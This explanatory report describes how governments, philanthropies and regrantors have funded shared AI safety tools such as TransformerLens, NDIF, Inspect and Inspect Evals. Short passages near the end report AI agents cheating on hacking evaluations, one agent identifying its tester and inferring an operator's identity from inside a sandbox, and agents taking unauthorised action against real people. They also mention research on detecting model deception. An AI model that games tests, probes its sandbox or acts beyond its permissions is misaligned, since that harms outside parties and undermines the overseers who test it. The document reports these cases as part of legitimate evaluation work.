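# How funders have financed shared AI safety research infrastructure

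## What is shared AI safety research infrastructure, and how can it be paid for?

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people can prevent it. Governments, philanthropic funders and AI companies fund it. Some of that money pays for findings, such as a measurement of how often a model deceives its users. Some pays for what is usually called infrastructure, the things other researchers need in their own work, such as software libraries, models running on shared computers and collections of tests.

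Two small payments show the difference. In March 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund, a donor-supported fund that made many small AI safety grants, approved $167,480 for four researchers to spend six months on ways of checking advanced AI systems for dishonesty. In July and August 2025 three people gave a total of about $18,000 to sustain TransformerLens, a free software library for looking inside language models. They drew on budgets they held through Manifund, a platform that passes donors' money to researchers. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists the money as bridge funding, which keeps a project running until a longer grant arrives.

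The dishonesty grant paid for an attempt to answer a research question. According to *April 2023*, the fund's report on its grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the evaluator asked whether success would help to make AI safe and how likely this team was to succeed. He thought the work might lead to slightly better monitoring, though not to a full solution. Those questions don't suit a software library such as TransformerLens well, because it has no research result of its own and its value depends on what other people find with it.

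### Infrastructure and findings

Shared research infrastructure is software, hosted models, computing services, datasets or test collections that someone builds for other researchers to reuse. It needs continuing maintenance after its release, which includes fixing, updating, documenting and supporting it. A finding is a research result, such as a measurement, a demonstration or a new method, and researchers usually publish it as a paper.

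Many projects produce both research findings and tools that others can use. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent computer chips for a study of whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. In their report on the fund's next round of grants, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues wrote that the study produced a paper, which found that the models do not naturally do so, and a benchmark, a fixed set of tests that other people can run on other models. The fund also paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months to create tools for other safety researchers, but the results that Zhang and colleagues singled out were findings about the insides of language models.

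Research teams also often release the code behind a paper. Anyone can then use it, but the team wrote it to run one experiment and may never work on it again. Looking at what the funder asked for helps distinguish infrastructure grants from research grants. Clymer's grant paid for a finding and also produced a reusable benchmark, while a grant to keep that benchmark working for five years would have funded infrastructure.

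### Four kinds of infrastructure

A language model computes its answers using billions of numbers, called parameters, that are set automatically during training, so the steps it follows are hard to find. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained model when it computes an answer. Researchers look at activations, the intermediate numbers that the model produces as it works through a text. The method behind the dishonesty grant, for example, searches the activations for a pattern that tracks whether a statement is true. It uses the rule that the probability of a statement and the probability of its negation should add up to one. This research requires software that can access the activations.

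TransformerLens is a software library that does this. It can load more than 9,000 open models. While a model runs, a researcher can save any activation, or edit, remove or replace it to see whether the model's answer changes. Neel Nanda wrote the library after leaving the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic. Nanda explained that there was good open software for using and training models, but very little for examining their internals.

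A library is of little use to researchers whose computers cannot hold the model. Large models often have more than 100 billion parameters, and the systems that companies use to serve them to customers are unsuited to studying their internal computations. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a hosted service developed by a team at Northeastern University in Boston, runs large open models on shared machines and gives researchers free remote access to them, including their internals.

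Evaluation means studying a model from the outside, with structured tests of what it can do or how it behaves. In *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's free framework for writing these tests, each test has three parts. A dataset holds the questions and target answers. A solver puts each question to the model, perhaps with extra prompting or tools. A scorer compares the output with the target. In one sample question, Hannah moves a sweater from a bucket to a pantry, and the model is asked where she will look for it. The target answer is "pantry". Tests of hacking skill or resistance to misuse have the same three parts but need far more supporting infrastructure.

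Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests for that framework. By September 2025 it held more than 90, covering subjects from mathematics to cybersecurity. Arcadia Impact, the London organisation that manages the collection, says in its funding proposal, *Inspect Evals*, that without it users would have to fall back on "unmaintained research code from individual repos". *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes running leading models on part of each newly ported test to check that the scores came within 5% of the original ones. They often did not, because the original authors had left out details of their settings.

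Pythia is a family of open-weight models (models whose learned parameters anyone can download and run) built for studying how models develop during training. Researchers cannot study this from a finished model alone, so the nonprofit institute EleutherAI released Pythia in 2023 with checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved partway through training, and a record of the order in which the training data was used. Researchers can therefore trace when a model gained an ability and which data it had been trained on by then.

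### Ways of paying

With a research grant, a researcher proposes a project, and the funder's staff or outside reviewers choose among the proposals. The terms tend to be short. Leading AI companies and several philanthropies back the AI Safety Fund, which capped projects at one year and $500,000 in a 2024 call for proposals, *AI Agent Verification and Evaluation*. The fund chose 11 winners from more than 100 proposals to that call and others from around the same time. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists both benchmarks and studies among the winners.

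A research grant covers maintenance only if the applicant asks for it and the funder agrees. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, paid $99,330 for a year of work to build and maintain websites and other digital infrastructure for people entering the field, although two of the managers who examined the application in detail doubted that it was good enough. The fund has since closed. Its successor supports individuals, new organisations and "existing organizations with new projects", according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, and routine upkeep of an old library does not easily fit that description.

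A cooperative agreement is a US federal award that, unlike an ordinary grant, keeps the agency involved in the project. The agency picks the recipient after a formal review. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) used a four-year agreement for NDIF. It has also offered a single agreement worth up to $35 million and lasting up to five years for other shared AI computing. The operator must run the service during the term and needs a new award or another backer after that.

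Under a government contract, an agency buys a defined service from an outside supplier, and that service can include maintenance. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, sought a contractor to "design, develop, operate and maintain" an arena in which people would attack new security tools to test them. It invited bids for tooling and for fundamental research through separate tracks. The agency decides what it needs and for how long, so a contract may be short. The one that Arcadia Impact expected for Inspect Evals in the autumn of 2025 was for three months.

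A public body can also assign its own salaried staff to a tool, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done with Inspect, which it created. The body's managers make decisions about the tool, and fixing bugs is part of the staff's job. The arrangement lasts as long as the posts exist and the engineers aren't moved to more urgent work.

Regranting is much quicker, but the grants are much smaller. A donor gives a budget to an expert, called a regrantor, who awards it on their own judgement. In 2025 Manifund gave each regrantor at least $100,000, expected grants of $5,000 to $50,000, and could pay recipients within a week. One person who knows a tool well can therefore rescue it without convincing a committee. Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens, gave most of its bridge money, as well as $7,000 towards SAELens, a related interpretability library, and its maker's other projects.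 A regrant can pay for maintenance, but grants this small cover only months of it, and Manifund itself regards the yearly budgets of organisations as a job for larger funders.

The owners of computing equipment can provide time on it for free, and they decide who gets time and how much. NDIF runs on equipment at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, which NCSA announced in *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. Free computing time removes what can be the largest bill for a hosted service, but the service still needs money to pay engineers to maintain the software.

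Finally, a company may decide on its own to give away a tool that it built for its researchers. This shares work already done, but later repairs depend on whether the company keeps engineers on the tool or pays somebody else to take it over. Many internal tools are never released. Nanda modelled much of TransformerLens on Garcon, an internal Anthropic tool, and had to write an open equivalent from scratch.

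One tool may use several of these at once. Inspect Evals has had government contracts, regrants, and help from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, with organising its volunteers.

| Tool | Funder | Form of payment | Amount | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | Three Manifund regrantors | Regrants | About $18,000 | July–August 2025 |
| SAELens and related projects | One Manifund regrantor | Regrant | About $7,000 | August 2025 |
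| NDIF | NSF | Cooperative agreement | $9 million announced | May 2024 to April 2028 |
| NDIF | NCSA | Free computing time | In kind | Announced 2024 |
| Inspect | AISI | Salaried public staff | No figure in Inspect's documentation | From 2024 |
| Inspect, work by an outside contributor | One Manifund regrantor | Regrants | About $20,000 | August–September 2025 |
| Inspect Evals | AISI | Government contracts | About £110,000 of work delivered, by Arcadia Impact's estimate, and £53,000 expected | January–November 2025 |
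| Inspect Evals | Three Manifund regrantors | Regrants, as bridge funding | $50,000 | October 2025 |
| Inspect Evals, volunteer programme | Coefficient Giving | Form not given by Abbas and colleagues | Not given | By July 2025 |
| Pythia | Not named in EleutherAI's own history | Not given | Not given | Released 2023 |

NSF announced $9 million for NDIF but commits the money in steps. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a record of the federal award, shows $1,609,400 committed at the start and $6,191,643 by August 2025.

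### Why users do not simply pay

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid. A freely shared software library such as TransformerLens meets both conditions, because anyone can install it without paying or leaving less for others.

Suppose, for example, that a library costs £200,000 a year to maintain and saves each of 100 research teams £5,000 worth of work. Together the teams gain £500,000, so the maintenance is worth paying for. But a team paying alone would spend £200,000 to save £5,000, so no team will do it. In general, n users who each gain b should want the work done whenever n × b exceeds its cost C, but a single user has reason to pay the whole bill only if b alone exceeds C. The teams could share the bill, but each would gain more if the other 99 paid and it did not.

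Inspect Evals is much like this. Its users include AISI, RAND (a research organisation), METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AISI was paying for most of the upkeep through its contracts. Too little upkeep made more work for users. Arcadia Impact reported that people who did not trust a test's implementation were running their own quality checks, repeating work that others had done. The scientists who first write a test have little reason to prevent this, since careful engineering takes time and earns them few rewards.

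The textbook case fits some tools better than others. A user as large as AISI may gain enough from a tool to pay most of the bill alone, even though everyone else then benefits for free. Hosted services differ because a chip running one researcher's experiment cannot run another's at the same time, and NDIF's operators could in principle charge for access or turn people away. Even with plain software, where any number of people may be able to use the code, maintainers have limited time. Arcadia Impact found that its workload rose with the number of users and contributors, mostly because more people were submitting changes for review.

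Published findings are public goods too, so this argument alone does not explain why a tool should be harder to fund than a paper. Timing probably matters more, because a paper needs little further money once it is published and its authors have their credit. A test collection can stop working when someone else changes software it relies on. Arcadia Impact described evaluations that broke entirely after a new version of the widely used Hugging Face software came out. Abbas and colleagues, who maintain the collection and so stand to benefit, called for "sustained" and "coordinated" funding, which a one-year grant does not provide.

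## Why did the US National Science Foundation fund the National Deep Inference Fabric?

NSF funded NDIF because academics could download the largest open-weight models but mostly could not study them. David Bau, the Northeastern University computer scientist who leads the project, wrote in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (2024) that models beyond about 100 billion parameters need hardware and engineering that most academics do not have.

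### Models too large to study

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes of memory at the usual two bytes each. The high-end graphics processing units (GPUs) that university labs used to run language models at the time held 80 gigabytes each, so a lab needed at least 11 just to load this model. A server usually holds eight GPUs, so the lab also had to split the model across servers and write experiments that still worked after the split.

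Most interpretability papers were studying models much weaker than the best open ones available. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) looked at 184 interpretability papers and noted the largest open-weight model each one studied. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects. Guessing earns about 25%.

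The survey shows that a gap existed but is weaker evidence of its cause. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built NDIF, suggested that engineering and infrastructure barriers may explain part of the gap. Some researchers may also have preferred small models because these models are easier to understand, and cheaper access to large models would do little to change that preference.

### How an experiment runs

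Researchers write experiments for NDIF in NNsight, a free library that extends PyTorch, the widely used software for building neural networks. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a short example. The model reads the words "The truth is the", and the researcher changes three neurons, which are single numbers among its activations. Setting them to a high value makes the model reverse its meaning and produce a word such as "lie" instead of "truth". On NDIF the experiment has five steps:

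1. The researcher writes a few lines of code on a laptop. They set the three neurons to 10 at the last word and ask for the model's output. The laptop holds an outline of the model without its parameters.
2. NNsight records these instructions without carrying them out. The record, called an intervention graph, lists each operation and where it connects to the model.
3. The researcher adds the setting "remote=True", and NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file.
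4. NDIF passes the graph to the machines that hold the model, each of which may have only a slice of it. They run the model on the sentence and make the researcher's changes at the chosen points.
5. NDIF sends back the values that the researcher asked to save. These can be the model's answer, its activations, or gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would affect the output.

A model's computation can be written as a graph in which arrows show which of its values V feed which of its operations A. The researcher's code adds a smaller graph with its own values V′ and operations A′. New arrows called getters carry values from the model into the researcher's operations (V to A′), and others called setters carry the results back into the model (V′ to A). The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an experiment can read an activation and change anything the model computes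 afterwards, but it cannot change a step that helped produce that activation.

This design lets several people use one copy of a model safely, because each experiment is a separate set of additions that leaves the stored model unchanged, and users cannot access the original parameters. Garcon, the internal Anthropic tool that inspired TransformerLens, needs a separate copy for every user. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that it lets researchers run arbitrary code on a model, which makes sharing a copy unsafe.

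### Why one shared copy costs less

Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* describes giving every scientist a separate copy of a large model as prohibitively expensive. One copy of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model fits on 11 GPUs. If ten labs study it using ordinary supercomputer time, each loads its own copy on its own machines, and together they occupy at least 110 GPUs. The memory needed for the model grows with each lab that loads a copy, whereas labs sharing one copy need only some additional working space for the experiments in progress.

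Sharing works because most experiments are short. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching, a standard method that copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones affect the answer. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, loading took about six seconds and the patching itself about a third of a second. Across models with up to 66 billion parameters, loading time grew almost in proportion to size. NDIF users skip that wait because the model is already loaded. Sending data to NDIF and back adds a delay, but it stayed roughly the same at every size, and NDIF was faster overall for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

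Another test compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each hold a few layers of a model. The two ran models at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because Petals has to send activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then receive them back.

These tests measured how long each approach took but not what it cost. A shared copy saves money only if enough people use it, since its GPUs cost about as much when idle. *eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a small European trial that shows how waste can arise. The team used NDIF's published code to set up its own service at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, with eight GPUs of 48 gigabytes each, and gave 16 researchers from seven countries free access for about six weeks. A 70-billion-parameter model took five of the GPUs and an 8-billion-parameter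 model took two. GPT-2 small, an old model whose parameters need less than one gigabyte, took up the whole eighth GPU because models could not share one.

The trial was otherwise encouraging. Use rose to more than 700 requests on one day in late June 2025, and the service handled most of them. Participants gave it an average of 4.2 out of 5 for how easy it was to start and use. But downloading activations took a long time, and models sometimes froze or crashed when spread over several GPUs. The group had picked 16 people with suitable projects from 29 applicants, so the ratings may be higher than ordinary users would give.

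### The award and the computers behind it

NSF's $9 million comes through cooperative agreement 2408455. HigherGov lists roughly $6.2 million as committed by August 2025, about a third of the way through the term. That was 69% of the announced total and left about $2.8 million for NSF to commit later.

The agreement pays for the hosted service, including the software that lets many researchers share a model; the NNsight library, which researchers can also use on their own computers; and a national training programme of online courses and workshops. Northeastern planned the training with a network of 63 universities and colleges that promotes technology in the public interest. Neither NSF's announcement nor the award record lists the amount for each part.

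Other NSF awards paid for most of the computing equipment the plan relied on. The 2023 award to install and operate DeltaAI, a supercomputer for AI research, was nearly $25 million, according to NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI*. NSF later added $4.9 million for DeltaAI and $4.9 million for Delta, an older companion system. The Delta money was for machines that could handle models needing more than a terabyte of GPU memory.

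The 2024 plan was to run NDIF on DeltaAI. By 2026, NDIF's *The Fabric* was describing a service that ran on Delta instead, without giving a reason for the change. Many other projects use both systems, and no published figure shows NDIF's share of their cost. NDIF's full public cost therefore exceeds $9 million by an unknown amount.

Other funders supported some of the people who built the National Deep Inference Fabric. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues thank Coefficient Giving for supporting six of them and Manifund's regrantors for supporting one.

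### NSF's reasons and Bau's

NSF funded NDIF mainly to let US researchers see the internal computations of leading models, which it said nobody in academia could then do. Cost was a related reason. According to the award description, the necessary computing is not practical for a single institution, and sharing would use it efficiently. NSF also expected the project to train graduate students and produce teaching materials for people in medicine, the social sciences and other fields.

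Safety was also among NSF's reasons for funding NDIF. Eleni Miltsakaki, the NSF program director for NDIF, said it would help researchers explore what makes language models safe and secure, and linked this to the White House's executive order on AI at the time. But most of the announcement is about understanding models and widening access to them, and NSF presented NDIF as a general scientific instrument with safety among its uses. In Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*, Bau similarly compared it to an MRI scanner that can read every neuron in a model at every moment.

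In July 2024, two months after the award began, Bau described a larger ambition that had more to do with safety. He argued that both of the usual ways of releasing a model are seriously flawed, because outsiders cannot examine the internals of a closed model and may be unprepared for new problems, while a company that publishes its model's parameters can never take them back. He gave the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people used to make sexual images of children after its developer released the parameters.

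Bau proposed a middle course in which a trusted host runs the model and outsiders study it through NNsight without receiving a copy. Auditors could inspect and change a closed model's internal computations as well as ask it questions. The host would prevent theft partly by limiting how much data users can download. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, so copying it would take 200 days if all users together could download 10 gigabytes a day. Bau thought a watchful host would notice such an attempt.

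He called the NSF service a possible pilot for commercial or regulatory versions. The award itself covers only research on models whose parameters are already public. Companies would have to agree before anyone could use NDIF to audit a closed model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues listed the lack of access to models such as GPT-4 and Claude as a key limitation and invited their developers to adopt the approach. All the models NDIF listed in 2026 were open-weight.

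The argument for public money also changed with the politics. In March 2025, NDIF shared recommendations to NSF and the White House science office that Bau's group had written with other interpretability researchers (NDIF, 2025). In summary, they argued that AI "dominance" comes from interpretability.

### How NSF separates infrastructure from research

NSF judges every proposal, whether for a tool or a study, on intellectual merit and broader impacts. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), an NSF call for research proposals, defines intellectual merit as a project's potential to advance knowledge and broader impacts as its potential to benefit society. NSF's examples of broader impacts include "enhanced infrastructure for research and education". A proposal has to do well on both criteria. Reviewers also consider whether the ideas are original, the plan is sound, the team is qualified and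 the resources are adequate.

These criteria allow NSF to fund a tool but don't specify how reviewers should compare it with a study. Reviewers can judge a study's research question directly, but a service such as NDIF advances knowledge mainly through other people's experiments, so they have to estimate how many people will use it and what they will find. The official description of the NDIF award includes NSF's standard statement that it met both criteria. NSF keeps reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot see how the reviewers made that judgement or which proposals were rejected.

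NSF separates AI research from shared infrastructure mainly through its budgets. HigherGov lists the Division of Information and Intelligent Systems, which funds AI research, as the office that made the NDIF award, but the money came from the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which pays for shared computing and software.

Larger projects can draw on NSF's Mid-Scale Research Infrastructure programme, which reserves money for infrastructure too big for an ordinary research grant and too small to be a national facility. In August 2025 NSF used the programme to award $75 million to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, to build open models for scientists. The chip company NVIDIA added $77 million. According to NSF's record of the award, *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science*, NSF's share comes from its major research equipment account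 under a cooperative agreement that lasts until July 2030, and the agency has committed $18.1 million so far.

The award is more than eight times the size of NDIF's, and safety was not among the main reasons for it. NSF said that building and studying powerful models had become too expensive for universities, and that open American models would speed up science and strengthen US leadership in AI. Safety researchers may still benefit, because Ai2 publishes its training data, methods and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. This lets people study how a model came to behave as it does, as they can with Pythia.

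Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) makes an economic case for this openness. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of the work of training a model goes into exploration before the final version. A company usually keeps the lessons to itself, so others have to repeat the experiments. By May 2026 the project had new computers running and had helped produce several models, along with nine datasets for work with images and video. Ai2 plans to offer the infrastructure to researchers at little or no cost in the long term.

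NSF also leads the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing time, data and software from 13 other federal agencies and 28 private contributors. According to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, NAIRR has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024, and NDIF is one of the projects using its resources. In September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it had won the agreement to run NAIRR's operations centre. Bruch (2026) puts the agreement at $35 million over five years. NSF pays for the centre from its normal yearly budget. FedScoop reported that bills to establish NAIRR in law had not passed.

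### A safety programme that paid for research

While NDIF was taking shape, NSF was also running a programme devoted to AI safety, called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. NSF planned to spend $20 million on it over the 2023 and 2024 financial years, making about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 for up to three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million for up to four. All awards were to be standard grants.

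Coefficient Giving recommended $5 million for the programme, which would be a quarter of the total if NSF counted it within the $20 million. It said the money was for foundational research into ways of guaranteeing the safety of machine learning systems. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, the foundation it advises, could observe the review, read unsigned reviews and see the projects' reports, but NSF decided which proposals to fund. Employees of the two organisations could not take part in any proposal.

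The programme's rules suited research projects. Applicants had to define safety for their system, state the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would test for it. Larger projects had to experiment on a real system. The call invited new methods for inspecting a model's internal logic, so an interpretability study could have qualified. NDIF would have been a poor fit because it does not claim that any particular system is safe, and its budget is six times the programme's largest award.

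The first round of awards followed the same pattern. NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. A team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison set out to detect inputs unlike a system's training data. Harvard researchers sought mathematical assurances that generative AI would behave as intended. University of Virginia researchers planned a framework for stress-testing the software in self-driving vehicles. Others might reuse that framework, but NSF did not describe any of the 11 projects as a shared service for the field.

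| NSF award or programme | What it pays for | Announced amount | Largest outside contribution named | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | Hosted models, NNsight and training | $9 million | None in the award record | 4 years |
| DeltaAI | A supercomputer and its operation | Nearly $25 million, then $4.9 million | None in NCSA's announcement | From 2023 |
| Open multimodal models | Open models and tools for scientists | $75 million | $77 million from NVIDIA | 5 years |
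| NAIRR operations centre | Running a national pool of AI resources | $35 million | None in the announcement | 5 years |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Research projects on safety | $20 million planned | $5 million from Coefficient Giving | Up to 4 years per project |

NDIF therefore did not have to compete directly with these studies for funding. But NSF's computing directorate ran both the safety programme and the NDIF award, so at some level its managers were dividing one budget between them. NSF has not published an account of how they did so.

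### What NDIF had delivered by 2026

By early 2025, NDIF was open to users and hosting two versions of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The team released two major updates to NNsight that year. In October it opened a public test of Workbench, a website where people can examine the internals of a 405-billion-parameter model without writing code. It also tested a system for loading models on request, so that researchers would not be limited to a short fixed list. The training work included tutorials that take researchers through the main results of published papers.

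By June 2026 the service had one server with eight H200 GPUs and six servers with four older A40 GPUs each, according to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*. Its models included the 405-billion-parameter Llama and the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. NDIF labelled these two "warm", which usually means ready to load but not yet running, and two smaller Llama models "hot". The eight H200s together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so they can hold the largest Llama but have little room for a second model of that size. Researchers who want different very large models may therefore have to take turns.

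NDIF offers free access to the NSF-funded computers to researchers and students who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Anyone anywhere can use the NNsight software on their own machines, and others have built on it. *nnterp* (2025) describes a library that gives 21 families of models the same interface, so researchers can run one experiment on many models without rewriting it. The Northeastern team lists that library among the project's three core tools in *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract.

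NDIF reports that more than 110 published papers have used its service or NNsight, and that its online community has more than 1,200 members. The paper count shows that researchers found the tools useful, but it does not separate studies of small models run with NNsight on a university computer from studies that needed NDIF's machines. NSF's main reason for the award was to enable researchers to study large models, and the count does not measure how many could do so because of it.

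A new survey of which models researchers study would be better evidence. The 2026 abstract still relies on the original count of 184 papers, which describes the field before NDIF was widely available. It also lists some subjects researchers have studied with NDIF, such as how models represent concepts shared between languages and how they reason about what other people believe.

The award ends in April 2028, and NDIF's description of the service includes no plan for what happens then. Because the code is public, another university could run its own version, as the Ansbach group did, but it would need GPUs and engineers. NSF says that NAIRR will move from a pilot to "a sustained national capability". In 2026 NSF also announced a programme of state and regional hubs to give more researchers computing power and data. Either might supply NDIF with machines after 2028, but neither announcement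 commits NSF to paying the engineers who maintain NDIF and NNsight.

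## Why did the UK government build Inspect with its own staff?

NSF paid a university to build NDIF, whereas the UK government employed the people who built Inspect. AISI needed the software for its own tests of AI models. In its announcements, the government explained why it gave Inspect away, but not why it used salaried staff instead of a contractor or a grant. What the software does and how AISI uses it suggest some likely reasons.

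### How an Inspect evaluation runs

A model can answer the question about Hannah's sweater in one reply. A test of hacking skill can take dozens of steps. Husain (2025), in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, gives the example of a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Inspect runs such a test as follows:

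1. The dataset supplies the challenge and the target answer, which is the hidden text.
2. The solver gives the model its instructions and a list of tools. In this test the tools let the model type commands into a computer and run programs in the Python language.
3. The model asks to use a tool, Inspect carries out the request, and the solver shows the model the result. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches the tester's limit.
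4. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps the model's code away from the tester's own computer.
5. The scorer only has to match the text of a hidden flag, but for a longer answer the tester can have a second model do the marking.
6. The log records the whole run, including the messages, the commands, the score, any errors and the amount of text that the model processed.

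Other researchers can use the log to check how the model reached its answer. This matters because a correct answer can be misleading. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

The tester can run the same evaluation on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or another developer by changing the model's name in a single command, as the UK AI Security Institute's documentation shows. Inspect can also run dozens of evaluations at once. If a company's servers refuse a request or a connection fails, Inspect retries without repeating the questions it has finished. For riskier tests, it can wait for a person's approval before an action such as submitting a form on a website.

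### What other teams would have to write

To run a serious test, a team needs a connection to each company's models, a loop that carries out the model's requests, a secure sandbox, a way to recover from failures and a readable log. Without Inspect, it would have to write most of these itself. AISI wrote in June 2026 that every team attempting serious evaluation develops much of the supporting infrastructure from scratch, and that teams rarely document it.

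Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had already spent about a year developing its own framework and had used it to run tens of thousands of test samples. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains why Apollo switched to Inspect, AISI's framework, after a three-month trial. Apollo's partners used other frameworks, and converting tests for them had been painful. Apollo also expected Inspect to gain features that "would take us months to build ourselves", such as secure sandboxes for AI agents.

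Switching had drawbacks too. Apollo thought it might need weeks to convert its existing tests, and it gave up control over the software's design. It also worried that an outside team would be slower to add the features it wanted.

AISI's engineers helped overcome those doubts. They often answered complex questions within minutes or hours, and they added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them. Apollo also became convinced that the engineers would maintain Inspect for at least a few years. A team funded by one-year grants could not easily have offered that assurance.

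Inspect covers only part of what a large testing operation needs. AISI's researchers also need computers that can host the biggest open-weight models, and a way to track and audit their use of companies' models. In June 2026 AISI published an Engineering Playbook that describes how it meets these needs and includes the code it could release. METR, one of Inspect's heaviest users, has built its own system on top of Inspect for running larger evaluations.

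Keeping the tests secure takes continuing work as models improve. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of a human operator. Later that year AISI found that agents in a routine hacking test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October it described the security changes it had since made and the work that remained.

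### From internal tool to public release

J.J. Allaire, who led the work on Inspect, had founded RStudio, the company behind a popular program for statistical computing. He joined AISI as a staff engineer and, according to Husain, developed Inspect during a sabbatical there. By 2025 AISI was using Inspect for nearly all its automated evaluations.

AISI probably had good practical reasons to build Inspect in-house. It tests leading models before their release and has privileged access to AI companies, which an outside supplier might not have been able to share. Its engineers could also see what the testers needed and change the software quickly. A university team with a grant would have had its own research goals, and a contractor would have needed a specification while AISI was still working out how to test these models.

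The choice also depended on finding the right person. AISI was able to hire Allaire, an engineer with a long record of building widely used free software, but it could not count on keeping him. By June 2026 he had founded Meridian Labs.

The government announced Inspect's public release on 10 May 2024, although AISI's list of posts dates its notice to 21 April. AISI used the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code for free, including in commercial products. Interoperable Europe's *Inspect, the UK government backed open source AI testing platform* (2024) describes Inspect as a joint project with the Incubator for AI, another government technology team. The government's announcement describes it as AISI's work and mentions the incubator only as a partner in developing further tools.

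The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) gives the reasons for releasing Inspect. The government wanted people around the world to test models in a consistent way. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said that collaboration on testing required "a shared, accessible approach to evaluations". He hoped others would adapt the software and build on it, which would improve the quality of evaluations generally. He also described the release as an effort to "contribute back" to open-source AI, and named Pythia among the projects that had inspired it.

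The government also had a political reason. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said that releasing Inspect cemented the UK's position as the world leader in AI safety.

In *Case Study*, an essay for the open-source industry body OpenUK, Allaire (2024) put more weight on trust. If AISI's methods are public, independent researchers can check them, and policymakers who doubt AI companies' assurances have more reason to believe the results. Allaire argued that outside contributors had already made the tests more comprehensive and reliable than an isolated team could have. He also thought the release would give AISI influence over the standards other organisations follow.

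Allaire was describing his own project, and the essay gives no figures for these claims. Later evidence partly supports them. Husain reported in June 2025 that Inspect had more than 100 outside contributors and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among its users. A year later AISI counted more than 240 contributors. These counts include people who made a single small change, so they do not measure how much work AISI saved. Apollo's decision is better evidence for the argument about common methods, because Apollo had a working alternative and gave it up partly to make sharing easier.

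### A cost inside the staff budget

Because AISI built Inspect in-house, its managers could assign engineers to the tool without applying for a grant. They didn't have to promise outside reviewers a fixed set of results or compare the tool with university research projects, and they could change the plan as they learned what the testers needed.

This freedom makes the decision harder for outsiders to judge. AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year for the following four years (DSIT, 2025). The plan lists AISI's funding as a single line. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, but there is no published figure for how many of them work on Inspect or what it has cost.

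The cost of building Inspect is not public, although anyone can read its code. By contrast, NSF published the size and dates of the NDIF award.

Inspect still competes with AISI's other work for resources, even though it is funded from the staff budget. DSIT says the planned £60 million a year is meant to maintain AISI's current operations, but that is 9% below the 2025/26 figure, before accounting for inflation. An engineer who fixes Inspect for outside users is unavailable for AISI's own tests, and AISI's managers have no public rule for deciding between the two.

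### The money AISI gives away

AISI also funds outside researchers, and it has done so mainly through three programmes. All three held open competitions.

| Programme | Total | Size of each grant | Applications | Projects funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants | £8.5 million announced, with £4 million at first | Up to £200,000 | More than 300 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | More than 100 in three months | Not given in AISI's description |
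| Alignment Project | £27 million, including partners' money | £50,000 to £1 million | More than 800 | 60 |

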